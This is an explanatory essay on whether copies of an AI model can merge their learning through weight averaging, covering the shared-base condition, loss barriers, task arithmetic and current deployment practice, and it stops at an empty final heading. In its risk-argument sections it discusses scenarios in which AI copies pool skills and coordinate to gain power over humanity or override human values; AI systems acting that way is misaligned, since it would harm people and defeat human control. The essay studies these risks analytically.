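# Can copies of one AI model merge what they learn? The shared-base condition and the risk argument

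## The argument that AI copies can combine what they learn

An AI model such as GPT-4 or Claude is stored as a large file of numbers. The company that owns it can load that file onto thousands of computers and run thousands of copies at once. Some writers on AI have argued that these copies could learn different things and then combine it all in a single model, which people cannot do with their brains. They argue that AI could therefore become dangerous even if no single copy were smarter than a very capable person. The argument depends on this combining step, called merging, and experiments support merging mainly for models that started from the same numbers. Copies of one commercial model do start from the same numbers, so this limit may not matter for them, or a similar limit may appear after the copies have learned separately for a while.

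### The terms

A model's *weights* are the numbers inside its neural network. Training sets them, and they hold what the model has learned. An *instance* is one running copy of a deployed model, with the same weights as every other instance. An instance's *context* is the text and other input it is working with, which changes how the instance behaves but doesn't change its weights. Instances are like cooks in different kitchens of a restaurant chain, if all the cooks had the same schooling and came out identical. The weights correspond to what each cook learned in school, and the context corresponds to the order slip and the notes taped above the stove, which change what the cook makes but not the cook's training.

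*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on new data, which changes its weights. In the chain, this would be like sending one cook to pastry school for three months. A *fork* is a copy whose weights have changed through its own further training, like the cook who comes back from pastry school or a colleague who spent the same months learning fish. *Merging* combines forks into one model by arithmetic on their weights, usually averaging. The comparison with cooks fails here because, although the pastry cook can spend months teaching the fish cook, nobody can average them into a third cook who does both.

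Most of what today's instances learn on the job sits in the context and is lost when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia. An instance can leave notes for the next one, but notes are a poor way to pass on a skill. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), asks readers to imagine saxophone students who learn this way. One student plays for the first time and writes down what she noticed, then the next student, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries to play. Patel does not think AIs that work like this can do whole jobs as well as people do.

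### The five premises

Set out in steps, the risk argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems no smarter than the best humans could still be dangerous, if together they had advantages that no group of humans has.
2. One model runs as many instances at the same time.
3. The instances learn different things.
4. Someone (a developer, or the AI systems themselves) can combine what the instances learn in one model.
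5. The result is a capability that no human group has.

If all five hold, the danger does not have to wait for an AI that outclasses the best human minds one on one.

Premise 2 just describes how companies run these models. Premise 3 is true today in a weak sense, because instances meet different users and problems. But the argument needs instances that retain what they learn after a job ends, an ability researchers call continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the lack of this ability as one of the biggest problems on the way to general-purpose AI, though it also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is more hopeful.

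It is less obvious why premise 5 should follow from premise 4. Human teams pool knowledge too, and a merged model might be no better than a well-run team. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) gives an example of how it could be better. A connection between a phenomenon in economics and one in physics may be visible only to someone who knows both fields deeply. An economist and a physicist could find it by explaining their fields to each other at length, but they would first have to suspect that the explanation was worth the trouble. A single mind with both bodies of knowledge could notice the connection with little effort. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has addressed the separate question of how large such gains would be by estimating how fast copies could learn in parallel.

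Premise 1 is missing a step, because a large capability does harm only if someone or something uses it harmfully. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, supplies that step. He sees the crucial risk as people creating digital minds that have very different goals from humanity's and more "optimization power" than humanity. He uses that term for a general ability to achieve goals, which depends on allies and resources as well as intelligence. Because he compares the power of the digital minds *as a group* with humanity's, each mind could be fairly ordinary.

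### The claim as a warning

The idea is older than chatbots. Sotala and Valpola wrote about uploads, hypothetical human minds that run as software, at a time when most authors assumed that uploads might multiply but would then stay separate. They proposed joining uploads in a way that is recognisably merging. Each stream of thought changes the strengths of synapses, the brain's rough equivalent of weights, and the joined mind combines those changes in one shared memory. Much of the paper concerns why minds might want this, how one might build the connections, and what would become of personal identity. Sotala and Valpola suggest that minds willing to merge could outcompete minds that refuse, but they leave open whether the long-run outcome would be desirable, so the paper is hard to count as a warning.

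Sotala's solo paper of the same year comes close to containing all five premises. It argues that copying a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it, that copies with the same goals can co-operate without free riders, and that once one mind has mastered a skill, it can pass the skill to all the others. Human organisations can add members, Sotala writes, but they get none of these co-operative advantages and lose efficiency as they grow. He also thinks that people have paid too much attention to the scenario in which an AI becomes superintelligent within hours or weeks, since digital minds that develop over years or decades would be dangerous as well. He is guarded about premise 4, because minds can trade skills only to the extent that skills can be separated into modules, and most of the advantages he lists shrink if digital minds turn out to be hard to understand and modify.

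Part of premise 1 would hold even if premise 4 were false. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that groups of related uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for the group could raise the risk of overriding human values, though he thought they might also help solve global coordination problems. This risk comes from the copies' capacity and coordination, so it would exist even if they couldn't pass on what they learned to each other.

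In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machine intelligence, Nick Bostrom writes that a billion copies of an AI program could synchronise their databases from time to time, so that every copy knows what any copy learned in the previous hour. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list of advantages that includes this claim. Bostrom pictures the copies swapping data files, so premise 4 has to establish that a skill held in a network's weights can be shared in the same way.

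The best-known version comes from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, who left Google in 2023 and began to warn about AI in public. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), starts from hardware. A brain's knowledge depends on the quirks of that particular brain, so it dies with its owner unless a student learns to imitate the teacher, which Hinton calls slow and painful. Digital computers run exactly the same model on different machines. Thousands of identical agents can therefore each study a different dataset and share the results by averaging their weight changes. In symbols, if the agents all start from weights *w*, and agent *i*'s dataset produces a change Δᵢ, then each of the *n* agents moves to

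*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

and all of them are identical again, each with some trace of every dataset. Talking to the broadcaster for the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* (2023), he compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them has learned.

Hinton's evidence is that GPT-4 and Gemini know thousands of times more than any one person, but they gained that knowledge when companies trained them, before release. This evidence does not show that copies can learn on the job and then combine their lessons. His remark about 10,000 people is false if taken literally as a description of chatbots in use, because what a user teaches one instance does not reach the others. Hinton clearly offers the claim as a warning, since he called AI an "existential threat" in remarks that MIT Sloan reported. But the catastrophe he describes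 comes from machines that become much more intelligent than people, partly because they share what they learn efficiently. His case does not include Premise 1, which allows that the individual copies may be no smarter than the best humans.

### The claim as an economic forecast

Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) makes the boldest claims about merging, and applies them to companies. The essay, which he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can do, and asks what a firm staffed entirely by such systems would be like. Patel's view is very nearly premise 1 without the danger: he thinks most people focus on how smart each model will be and overlook the collective advantages, which in his view have nothing to do with "raw IQ".

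Patel's central figure is a "mega-Sundar", an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The real Pichai learns about his company from filtered reports and meetings. The AI version would send out specialised copies of itself to write strategy, review code and answer customers, then reabsorb what each had learned. Patel borrows the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's idea that societies innovate faster when they have more people and when information moves easily among them. An automated firm would have millions of workers and, in Patel's words, "perfect knowledge transfer".

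Although his prose sounds much more confident, he says at the top of the essay that he is only 25% sure it roughly describes how such firms will work, and he calls the whole thing "shooting-the-shit". He adds in a footnote that firms of AIs may want to keep communicating in discrete symbols instead of transferring knowledge perfectly, because having to compress one's experience is part of what turns it into insight.

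Patel's case does not depend on averaging weights, because the central model could also absorb lessons through written summaries, internal representations that the copies share, or direct edits to particular weights. He needs these other methods because many of his copies are *distilled*, meaning they are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. A smaller model has fewer weights than the original, so the two cannot be averaged number by number. An objection to weight merging therefore applies to only part of his argument.

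The essay has a section headed "Takeover", but it is about a commercial takeover, and Patel does not discuss human extinction. He asks whether the first fully automated firm would absorb the whole economy. He thinks this is not inevitable, because a firm that grows too large may miss information that markets would have provided. His main worry is that shareholders would know next to nothing about a company whose AI managers know everything.

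Nine or ten months later, Patel had moved closer to the risk argument. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), he interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever said the superintelligence he hopes to build would be something like a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old, who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it. Patel replied that if instances of one model learned every job in the economy at once and then combined what they had learned, the model would become "functionally" superintelligent, even if no AI rewrote its own software. He asked whether Sutskever expected broad deployment to lead to an intelligence explosion.

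Sutskever replied that rapid economic growth was likely, that its speed was hard to predict, and that countries with friendlier rules would grow faster. He neither endorsed nor disputed the claim about amalgamation. A few minutes later, Patel returned to the claim, called the situation "very precarious", and asked how anyone would make it go well. Sutskever talked about releasing AI gradually so that people can see what it is, and said the whole problem is the power. He accepted that AI could learn on the job and that many such learners would change the economy a great deal. Since he accepted the argument only up to premise 3, citing the conversation as his support for merging would be a mistake.

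Patel gave a reason to believe premise 4. Humans are possible and digital computers are possible, he said, so a system that learns as well as a human and can also merge its instances should be physically possible. The first half is fair, since people already learn quickly on the job. But the existence of computers shows only that exact copying is possible. Merging two networks that have learned different things is another operation, and neither people nor ordinary computers provide an example of it.

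Patel has kept returning to the idea. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025) discusses a passage in which Patel expects that pooling the experience of all deployed copies might set off an intelligence explosion, even with no further progress in algorithms. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he predicts that billions of human-like intelligences that copy and merge what they learn are one or two decades away. Both are forecasts, and they share premise 4 with the warnings.

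### The objection to premise 4

Experiments show that merging can work, but mainly for models fine-tuned from the same starting weights. Networks trained separately from different starting weights generally store what they learn in different ways, so averaging their weights one by one tends to damage what both have learned. A critic can therefore accept that AI models are easy to copy and that instances will one day learn on the job, but still deny that AI systems in general can combine what they learn.

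Bostrom partly anticipated this. He wrote that direct transfer of memories requires standardised formats, so it would not be easy between just any two machine intelligences, and that it would not work between the first uploads. Sotala and Valpola had described a similar difficulty with brains. Each side has to learn from experience what the other's signals mean, which they expected to take at least days and more likely months or years.

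The reply is that copies of one model already have a common starting point. A company that serves a model to millions of users trains one network and copies the file, so all the instances have identical weights, and any forks trained from them start from those weights. Hinton stipulates that his agents are identical, and Bostrom's billion copies all run one program. If merging requires a common starting point, the cases that worry Hinton and Bostrom seem to meet the requirement automatically, and the objection applies to models from rival companies but not to copies of a single model.

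However, the reply rescues premise 4 only if the shared starting point still helps after the copies have learned something. Instances that differ only in their contexts still have identical weights, so their weights contain nothing new to merge. Forks do have something new in their weights, but learning it moved those weights away from the ones they shared.

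## What the shared-base condition is and why merging depends on it

Models meet the shared-base condition if they were all trained from exactly the same set of weights, called the base. Merging needs something like this because it averages weights position by position, the first number in one model's file with the first number in the other's, and so on. The result makes sense only if the number at each position does the same job in both networks, and networks that start from different weights usually end up with those jobs at different positions.

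### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input, *x*, and two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂:

f(*x*) = relu(*w*₁·*x*) + relu(*w*₂·*x*)

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each relu term is a *hidden unit*, a part of the network that does one small calculation. With weights (1, −1), an input of 5 gives 5 + 0 = 5, and an input of −5 gives 0 + 5 = 5, so the network computes |*x*|, the size of a number without its sign. The weights (−1, 1) also compute |*x*|, with the two units' roles swapped. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0), and a network with those weights outputs 0 for every input, even though both original networks were correct.

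Larger networks allow far more swaps. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, that the *n* hidden units in a layer can be put in *n*! different orders without changing what the network computes. Ten units already have 3,628,800 orders, and nothing makes two separate training runs arrive at the same one.

Now suppose two forks start from the same base, (1, −1). One learns to weight positive inputs a fifth more, so its weights become (1.2, −1). The other learns to weight negative inputs a fifth less, so its weights become (1, −0.8). Their average is (1.1, −0.9), which keeps half of each change. An input of 5 now gives 5.5, compared with 6 in the first fork, and an input of −5 gives 4.5, compared with 4 in the second.

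Adding the forks' changes to the base works better here than averaging. A fork's *task vector* is its weights minus the base's weights, so the two task vectors are (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). Adding both to the base gives (1.2, −0.8), which keeps both changes in full. This is an easy case because the forks changed different weights. If they had pushed the same weight in opposite directions, their changes would have cancelled each other out.

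A task vector can also have the wrong effect when it is added to a different base. Suppose someone trains a network with weights (−1, 1) to count negative inputs for a fifth less. Its weights become (−0.8, 1), so its task vector is (0.2, 0). Adding this vector to (1, −1) gives (1.2, −1), which enlarges positive inputs and leaves negative ones unchanged.

### The loss barrier

Nobody can check by hand which unit does which job in a network with billions of weights. Researchers instead test the models that lie on the straight line between two networks. A network's *loss* is a number for how wrong its outputs are, so lower is better. If A and B are two sets of weights, every point on the line between them has the form αA + (1 − α)B, with α between 0 and 1, and the plain average is the point where α = ½. The *loss barrier* is the highest loss on the line minus the mean loss at its two ends:

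barrier(A, B) = max over α of loss(αA + (1 − α)B) − ½[loss(A) + loss(B)]

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula with the error rate in place of the loss. Song and Zheng instead subtract the loss of the worse endpoint, and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a weighted mean that depends on the position along the line. The three versions give the same result when the two networks are equally good.

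In the toy example, the networks on the line between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) compute |2α − 1|·|*x*|. Their mean squared error on the inputs 1 and −1 is 0 at both ends of the line and 1 in the middle, so the loss barrier is 1.

Two networks have *linear mode connectivity* when the barrier between them is about zero. A "mode" here is a solution that training has settled on. Frankle and colleagues count a rise in error of less than two percentage points as zero, to allow for noise. The straight line between two networks matters for merging because their average lies on it. Earlier work had found that *curved* paths of low loss connect most separately trained image networks, but those paths don't help with averaging.

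### How early in training the barrier disappears

Frankle and colleagues wanted to know how long a network must train before its copies will stay connected. In their method, *instability analysis*, they train one network for *k* steps and then make two copies. Both copies finish training on the same data, but with the examples in a different random order and with different random alterations to the images. They then measure the error along the line between the two finished networks, and repeat the procedure for many values of *k*.

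When *k* = 0, the copies share nothing but their random starting weights. For every network except the smallest, error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. As *k* grew the barrier shrank, and it disappeared quite early:

| Network | Images it learned to classify | Training completed when the barrier disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | none |
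| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 1.5% (step 1,000) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% (step 2,000) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (a large photo collection) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These figures are based on error on test images. On training images, the barrier disappeared later for ResNet-50 and did not disappear for Inception-v3 at any point the researchers tried.

For most networks, the shared base must therefore have trained long enough for its units' functions to stabilize, because starting both copies from the same untrained weights is not enough. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the outcome of training after this early stage as belonging to a fixed, linearly connected region.

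For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, whether copies stayed connected depended on the state of the base when they split, not on how long they trained afterwards. Copies made later have fewer steps left and therefore less time to drift apart. To test whether this mattered, Frankle and colleagues gave every pair a full-length training run after the split, however late it came. The barriers were indistinguishable from those measured with the shorter runs. But both copies always trained on the same images, and copies that learn different things might drift apart in other ways.

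### Merging forks of a trained model

A model that has finished its main training is long past the early unstable period. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang found that models fine-tuned from the same trained weights stay in one *basin*, a connected region of low loss. This finding inspired a practical merging method two years later.

Engineers who fine-tune a model usually do it many times with different settings and keep only the best fork. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the forks instead. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of images and captions, 72 times on ImageNet. The average of all 72 forks classified 79.97% of test images correctly, slightly below the best single fork's 80.38%. They also made a "greedy soup" by ranking the forks by accuracy on held-out images, starting with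 the best, and adding each of the others only if the average did not get worse. This kept five forks and scored 81.03%. With a much larger image model, ViT-G, the same method kept 14 of 58 forks and reached 90.94%, a record at the time, against 90.72% for the fork they would otherwise have chosen.

The gains on text were smaller. Soups made from BERT, an early language model from Google, beat the best single fork on two of four tasks, by 0.7 and 0.5 points. A more important limit for the risk argument is that the forks in a soup were all trained on the same task. Model soups show that forks of one base can be averaged without ruining performance, and that averaging can even improve it, but they don't show that one model can hold what forks learned about different things.

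Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, tested that directly. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, which included recognising car models, traffic signs, textures, satellite images and handwritten digits. They then computed a task vector τ for each fork and built merged models by the formula

merged = base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

The number λ controls how much of each lesson is added, and the researchers chose it by testing on held-out data. Setting λ to 1/*n* gives plain averaging, which is Hinton's rule for his identical agents. In the toy example, λ = ½ kept half of each lesson and λ = 1 kept both in full.

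The researchers scored each merged model as a percentage of what the specialised forks achieved on their own tasks. Models merged from two forks kept 98.9% of the forks' accuracy on average, and the best model merged from all eight kept 91.2%. These percentages somewhat overstate how much of the forks' learning survived merging, because before any fine-tuning the three sizes of CLIP in the study already scored roughly 54% to 69% of what their forks later scored. The best eight-way merge kept roughly 70% to 80% of the improvement from fine-tuning. That is still a lot for a method that needs no further training, and it is the best early evidence for premise 4, the claim that someone can combine what the copies learned in one model.

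Subtraction gives further evidence that a task vector holds a particular lesson. When Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a task's vector from the largest CLIP model, accuracy on that task fell by 45.8 points on average, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than three points. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered accuracy on the task by only about four points.

The researchers suspect that adding works so well because the task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, as (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) are in the toy example, which would keep the lessons from interfering. The vectors overlapped most for related tasks, such as the two kinds of digit recognition. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers a complementary explanation in terms of *features*, the intermediate values that a network computes on the way to an answer.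 Adding two task vectors to the base produces features close to the sum of the features from two models that each have one of the vectors added. It is still unclear why summed features should make a model good at both tasks.

Ilharco and colleagues also tested forks that other people had made. They fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, on four text tasks and found 427 other candidate forks of it on a public website. Adding the most helpful one for each task raised the average score by only half a point, from 78.1 to 78.6. Nobody had prepared these forks for merging, so they resemble copies that learn on the job more than the CLIP forks do. The researchers suggest that some of the people who made them may have used high learning rates, which move the weights further at each training step. In the CLIP experiments, a high rate harmed the merged model more than it harmed the forks.

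All of these experiments used forks of the same trained model, which the researchers list as a limitation. The study shows that merging works with a shared base, but it did not test merging without one.

### What the error bound promises

Song and Zheng give a mathematical reason for expecting a shared base to help. For two forks A and B,

loss(½A + ½B) − ½[loss(A) + loss(B)] ≤ (S/8)·‖A − B‖²

The left side is the damage from averaging, measured as the increase in loss over the mean loss of the two forks. On the right, ‖A − B‖² is the squared distance between the forks, which is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. S is a constant that limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Forks of one base tend to lie close together, so the bound allows little damage. In the toy example, the squared distance is 8 between the two networks with swapped units and 0.08 between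 the two forks, so the bound allows a hundred times less damage for the forks. The length of separate training matters because doubling the distance between forks quadruples the damage the bound allows.

The survey assumes that the loss is smooth, with no sudden changes of slope, and that both forks have finished training, so the slope at each is close to zero. Smoothness alone is enough to prove the inequality, so the bound holds even if a fork is still learning. But smoothness is a restriction, since relu has a sharp corner at zero, and nobody knows a useful value of S for a large language model. The shared base does not appear in the formula and helps only by keeping the distance small.

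The bound also does not guarantee that the merged model will know more than each fork did, which premise 4 requires. It only limits the harm that averaging can do. Suppose that the aim in the toy example is to learn both lessons, and measure squared error on the inputs 1 and −1. Each fork has a loss of 0.02 because it has learned only one lesson. The average has a loss of 0.01, and the model with both task vectors added has a loss of 0. But a merged model with a loss of 0.02 would also satisfy the bound, and it would be no better than either fork.

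### Architecture, ancestry and region

"Shared base" can suggest three requirements. Two models may share an *architecture* (the same number of weights in the same arrangement), an *ancestry* (both were trained from one set of weights), or a *low-loss region* (no loss barrier separates them).

Plain averaging needs a common architecture, but that isn't enough. The networks (1, −1) and (−1, 1) share an architecture, yet their average is (0, 0). Averaging without damage requires a common region, which researchers can confirm only by training the forks and testing the line between them. The shared-base condition refers to common ancestry, which is easy to check because a company knows which file it copied. The condition is useful to the extent that common ancestry predicts a common region.

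Usually it does, but not always. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 100 forks of BERT fine-tuned on the same task with the same settings. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. The forks differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer added for the task.

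The forks fell into two groups, with large barriers between the groups and much smaller ones inside them. The groups had almost the same average accuracy on ordinary test questions, at 84.4% and 83.9%. On a harder test, which used pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller group of 12 forks averaged 9.6%. The smaller group had learned to compare the words and ignore their order. In a similar experiment on a duplicate-question task, longer training did not bring the groups together, because forks near the centre of a group settled more firmly into it.

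Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering of hidden units that would align the groups of forks, and found that the units already matched. Even with matching units and a common ancestor, many pairs of forks could not be averaged safely, apparently because they had learned to solve the problem in different ways.

This complicates the risk argument, which depends on copies learning different things, but the result has limits. The small final layer started with different weights in each fork, so the forks were not completely identical at the start. When the researchers trained that layer alone first, the barriers became much smaller. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the forks differed only in the order of their examples, and one of 48 ended up separated from the rest. Forks of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was trained for longer, formed no clear groups,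 though the barriers between them were about as large as those between BERT's forks.

Wortsman and colleagues also found barriers between some forks of the same CLIP image model, mainly those fine-tuned with high learning rates. The greedy recipe left such forks out, which is one reason it beat the average of all 72. Forks of the same model are therefore likely to share a region, but how likely depends on how they were trained.

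### Joining models without a common ancestor

Common ancestry is not strictly necessary either. In the toy example, swapping the two units of (−1, 1) turns it into (1, −1) without changing what it computes, and the two networks then average perfectly. Researchers have tried to do the same with real networks by looking for changes that align the two networks' units without altering either network's behaviour.

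Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, have taken this furthest. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, internal signals can be rotated and rescaled as well as reordered without changing the model's output. Li and Shen first roughly align the two models to make their weights as similar as possible. They then train both models further, judging each adjustment by the loss on the line between the two sets of weights. The table gives some of their results for pairs of separately trained language models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

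| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after | Perplexity of the two originals | Perplexity of their average after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3 and 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Hugging Face, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

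The barriers fell considerably in every case, though the OLMo pair still had a substantial one. The largest models needed only about a day on four graphics processors. But the two models must have compatible architectures and split text into pieces the same way. The models in each Pythia pair were also trained on nearly the same text, since one used a large collection and the other used that collection with duplicates removed.

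A low barrier did not preserve the models' abilities either. On a science test, the original one-billion-weight Pythia models answered 83.9% of questions correctly, and the merged model answered 64.4% correctly. On a test of everyday physical reasoning with two possible answers, accuracy fell from 71% to 56%, not far above guessing. This may be partly because Li and Shen aligned the models on text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barriers on held-out text from the same collection. Some of the 6.9-billion-weight models near the ends of the line predicted that text better than either original, which suggests that the alignment had partly tuned them to it. Li and Shen think more alignment data might preserve more ability, but they have not tested this.

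Making networks much wider, with many more units in each layer, can remove the need for alignment. For example, a toy network widened to four weights could have the weights (1, −1, 0, 0), and another could have (0, 0, 1, −1). Both compute |*x*|, and so does their average, (½, −½, ½, −½), because each network's nonzero weights are where the other's are zero. Ito and colleagues trained pairs of image networks separately, at 16 or 32 times their usual width, and averaged them without any reordering. The merged networks lost between 0.5 and 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. Each layer's output was close to a scaled-down sum of the two originals' outputs, so the merged network behaved like the two originals with their predictions combined.

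That result is also hard to use in practice. The datasets were small collections of digits, clothing and simple photos, and nobody is likely to make a large language model 32 times wider just to merge it. The scaled-down outputs lowered the confidence of the merged networks' predictions, so the researchers had to recalibrate the networks with labelled examples to bring the loss barrier close to zero. Merging also failed when they weakened *weight decay*, a training setting that keeps weights small and, in these networks, confines them to a few of the available directions. Both networks in each pair had learned the same task, so the experiment didn't test whether a merged network could keep a skill that only one of them had.

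## Whether deployed copies meet the condition

Instances of one deployed model meet the shared-base condition, but only because their weights have not changed, so merging them has no effect. If two instances of the toy network both have weights (1, −1), their average is also (1, −1). Each instance's task vector is (1, −1) minus (1, −1), or (0, 0), and adding any number of these vectors to the base leaves it unchanged.

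The shared-base condition becomes useful once instances are trained separately and become forks. If a company trains one copy further on a hospital's cases and another on a law firm's contracts, the two forks share a base, and later training can't change that. Defenders of premise 4 are therefore right that forks of one model have the shared base that merging usually needs, but the identical copies that companies run today are not yet forks.

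The two situations are easy to confuse. Jacob Steinhardt forecast that in 2030 copies of a model could share knowledge *because* their weights are identical. A reader who saw the forecast in a forum post asked whether a copy with something to share wouldn't have different weights from the copy receiving it, if a model's knowledge is in its weights. The reader guessed that the copies would share changes to the weights they had in common, and that this would work if they had not diverged too much since they split. That guess is very close to the shared-base condition. The reader also asked why this was a forecast and not something AI could do already.

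The post's author replied that the forecast describes an arrangement like Hinton's, in which copies learn from their users and a central server averages their weight changes. As far as the author knew, deployed models did not learn this way. Companies trained them, released them and occasionally fine-tuned them, and between updates the models took in new information only through their contexts. The author was also unsure whether learning in parallel would be efficient.

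The copies have identical weights only before they learn and after the averaging. In between, they are forks with different weights, and they have something to share only during that stage.

### Who updates weights from use

For the best-known chatbots, the author's answer is still broadly right. Transformer reported in early 2026 that developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, so praising a chatbot doesn't change its weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* found no frontier model that could learn by updating its weights after release. In August 2026, Patel was still writing about continual learning as a future development.

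These products have memory, which works through the context. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's version developed. In 2024 the chatbot could save a detail during a conversation, usually when the user asked it to. Since 2025 a background process has also gone through a user's past chats and written up what seems worth keeping, and in 2026 OpenAI released a more capable version. The process can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Users can read a summary of these memories and correct it, which they could not do if the same facts were spread across billions of weights.

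Anthropic does something similar for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the agents save their lessons as files. Several agents can share the same files, and a developer can export them, trace a lesson to the session it came from or restore an earlier version. Lessons do pass between copies, but as text for later instances to read.

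Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, does change its models' weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company updates Composer, its coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's work with the current version and turns the users' reactions into a training signal. It then adjusts all of the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if it is not noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours. For Tab, a smaller product that suggests edits as people type, Cursor has said it needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step.

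Cursor can update the weights of Composer, its commercial model, several times a day based on what happens in use. It trains one central model on everyone's data and then replaces the old version everywhere. This isn't merging, because the instances never develop different weights.

Separate forks exist elsewhere. Google's Vertex AI lets customers fine-tune Gemini models with adapters, as Transformer notes. A startup called Trajectory helps businesses retrain open models on feedback from their own applications. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* names the legal AI company Harvey and the finance AI company Rogo among its clients. If two unrelated clients start from the same open model, their forks share a base. Neither source describes anyone averaging the forks.

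In some experimental designs, instances could become forks. Google researchers built Titans, a system that attaches a small memory network to a larger model. The main model's weights stay fixed during use, but the memory network changes its weights whenever the input is surprising. With this design, two conversations would produce two forks, at least of the memory network. The largest Titans model in the experiments had 760 million weights, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, far fewer than a commercial chatbot has.

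### How many forks there would be

Bostrom imagined a billion copies that synchronise what they know. If each copy had to keep its own weights between synchronisations, running them would be very expensive, for a reason Patel gives in his August 2026 essay.

A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to write each new token, and for a single conversation this takes far longer than the arithmetic that follows. Servers therefore use batching, which means processing many conversations together so that one fetch serves them all. Conversations can share a fetch only if they use the same weights.

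Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that uses only some of its weights for each token, needs a batch of more than 2,400 sequences to make full use of the hardware. Someone with a personal fork would usually have a batch of one, which he thinks could make the computing at least 100 times less efficient. A large company could fill the batches for its own fork, because its employees and AI agents would generate thousands of sequences at once. He concludes that personalised weights make more economic sense for big organisations than for individuals.

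If a developer's model is writing 2.4 million responses at any given moment, in batches of 2,400, the developer could divide that traffic among about 1,000 forks before its chips began to sit partly idle. That is within the range Hinton had in mind when he spoke of thousands of agents, but it is far fewer than one fork per conversation.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly predicts that companies will pay for versions of a model that continue to learn from their code, internal documents and staff messages, while ordinary chat users keep sharing one set of weights. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work.

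These figures are rough, and Patel calls the batch size "back-of-the-envelope math". He also assumes that a company's knowledge needs a full set of changed weights. An adapter, which is much smaller, might be enough. LoRA, the common type, stores the changes to a large table of weights as the product of two narrow tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of width 16 for it has only 131,072, which is 128 times fewer. A server can fetch the large table once for all customers and add each customer's small changes separately, so it loses much less of the benefit of batching.

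If adapters are enough, there could be far more forks than Patel's figures suggest, perhaps one for each regular user. But an adapter may not hold enough. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for changing a recipe but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

The batching limit also applies only to forks that serve users. A developer could run all its instances on one set of weights during the day, train a few hundred forks overnight on different parts of the day's work, and merge them before morning. None of those forks would serve users. The cost of serving personal weights therefore makes one way of producing many forks expensive, but it doesn't limit how many a developer could train and merge.

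In the essay, Patel says much less about how the forks would merge. He admits that he is "glossing over" the difference between updating one user's weights and pooling many forks into the main model. He thinks the pooling may be harder but expects researchers to solve it in time. He gives no reason for this, so premise 4 remains an assumption. He also predicts that AI systems will become more diverse as they learn from different experiences. Diversity would make merging the forks more useful, since each would know something the others didn't, but it could also make them harder to merge.

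### Cases that are harder to classify

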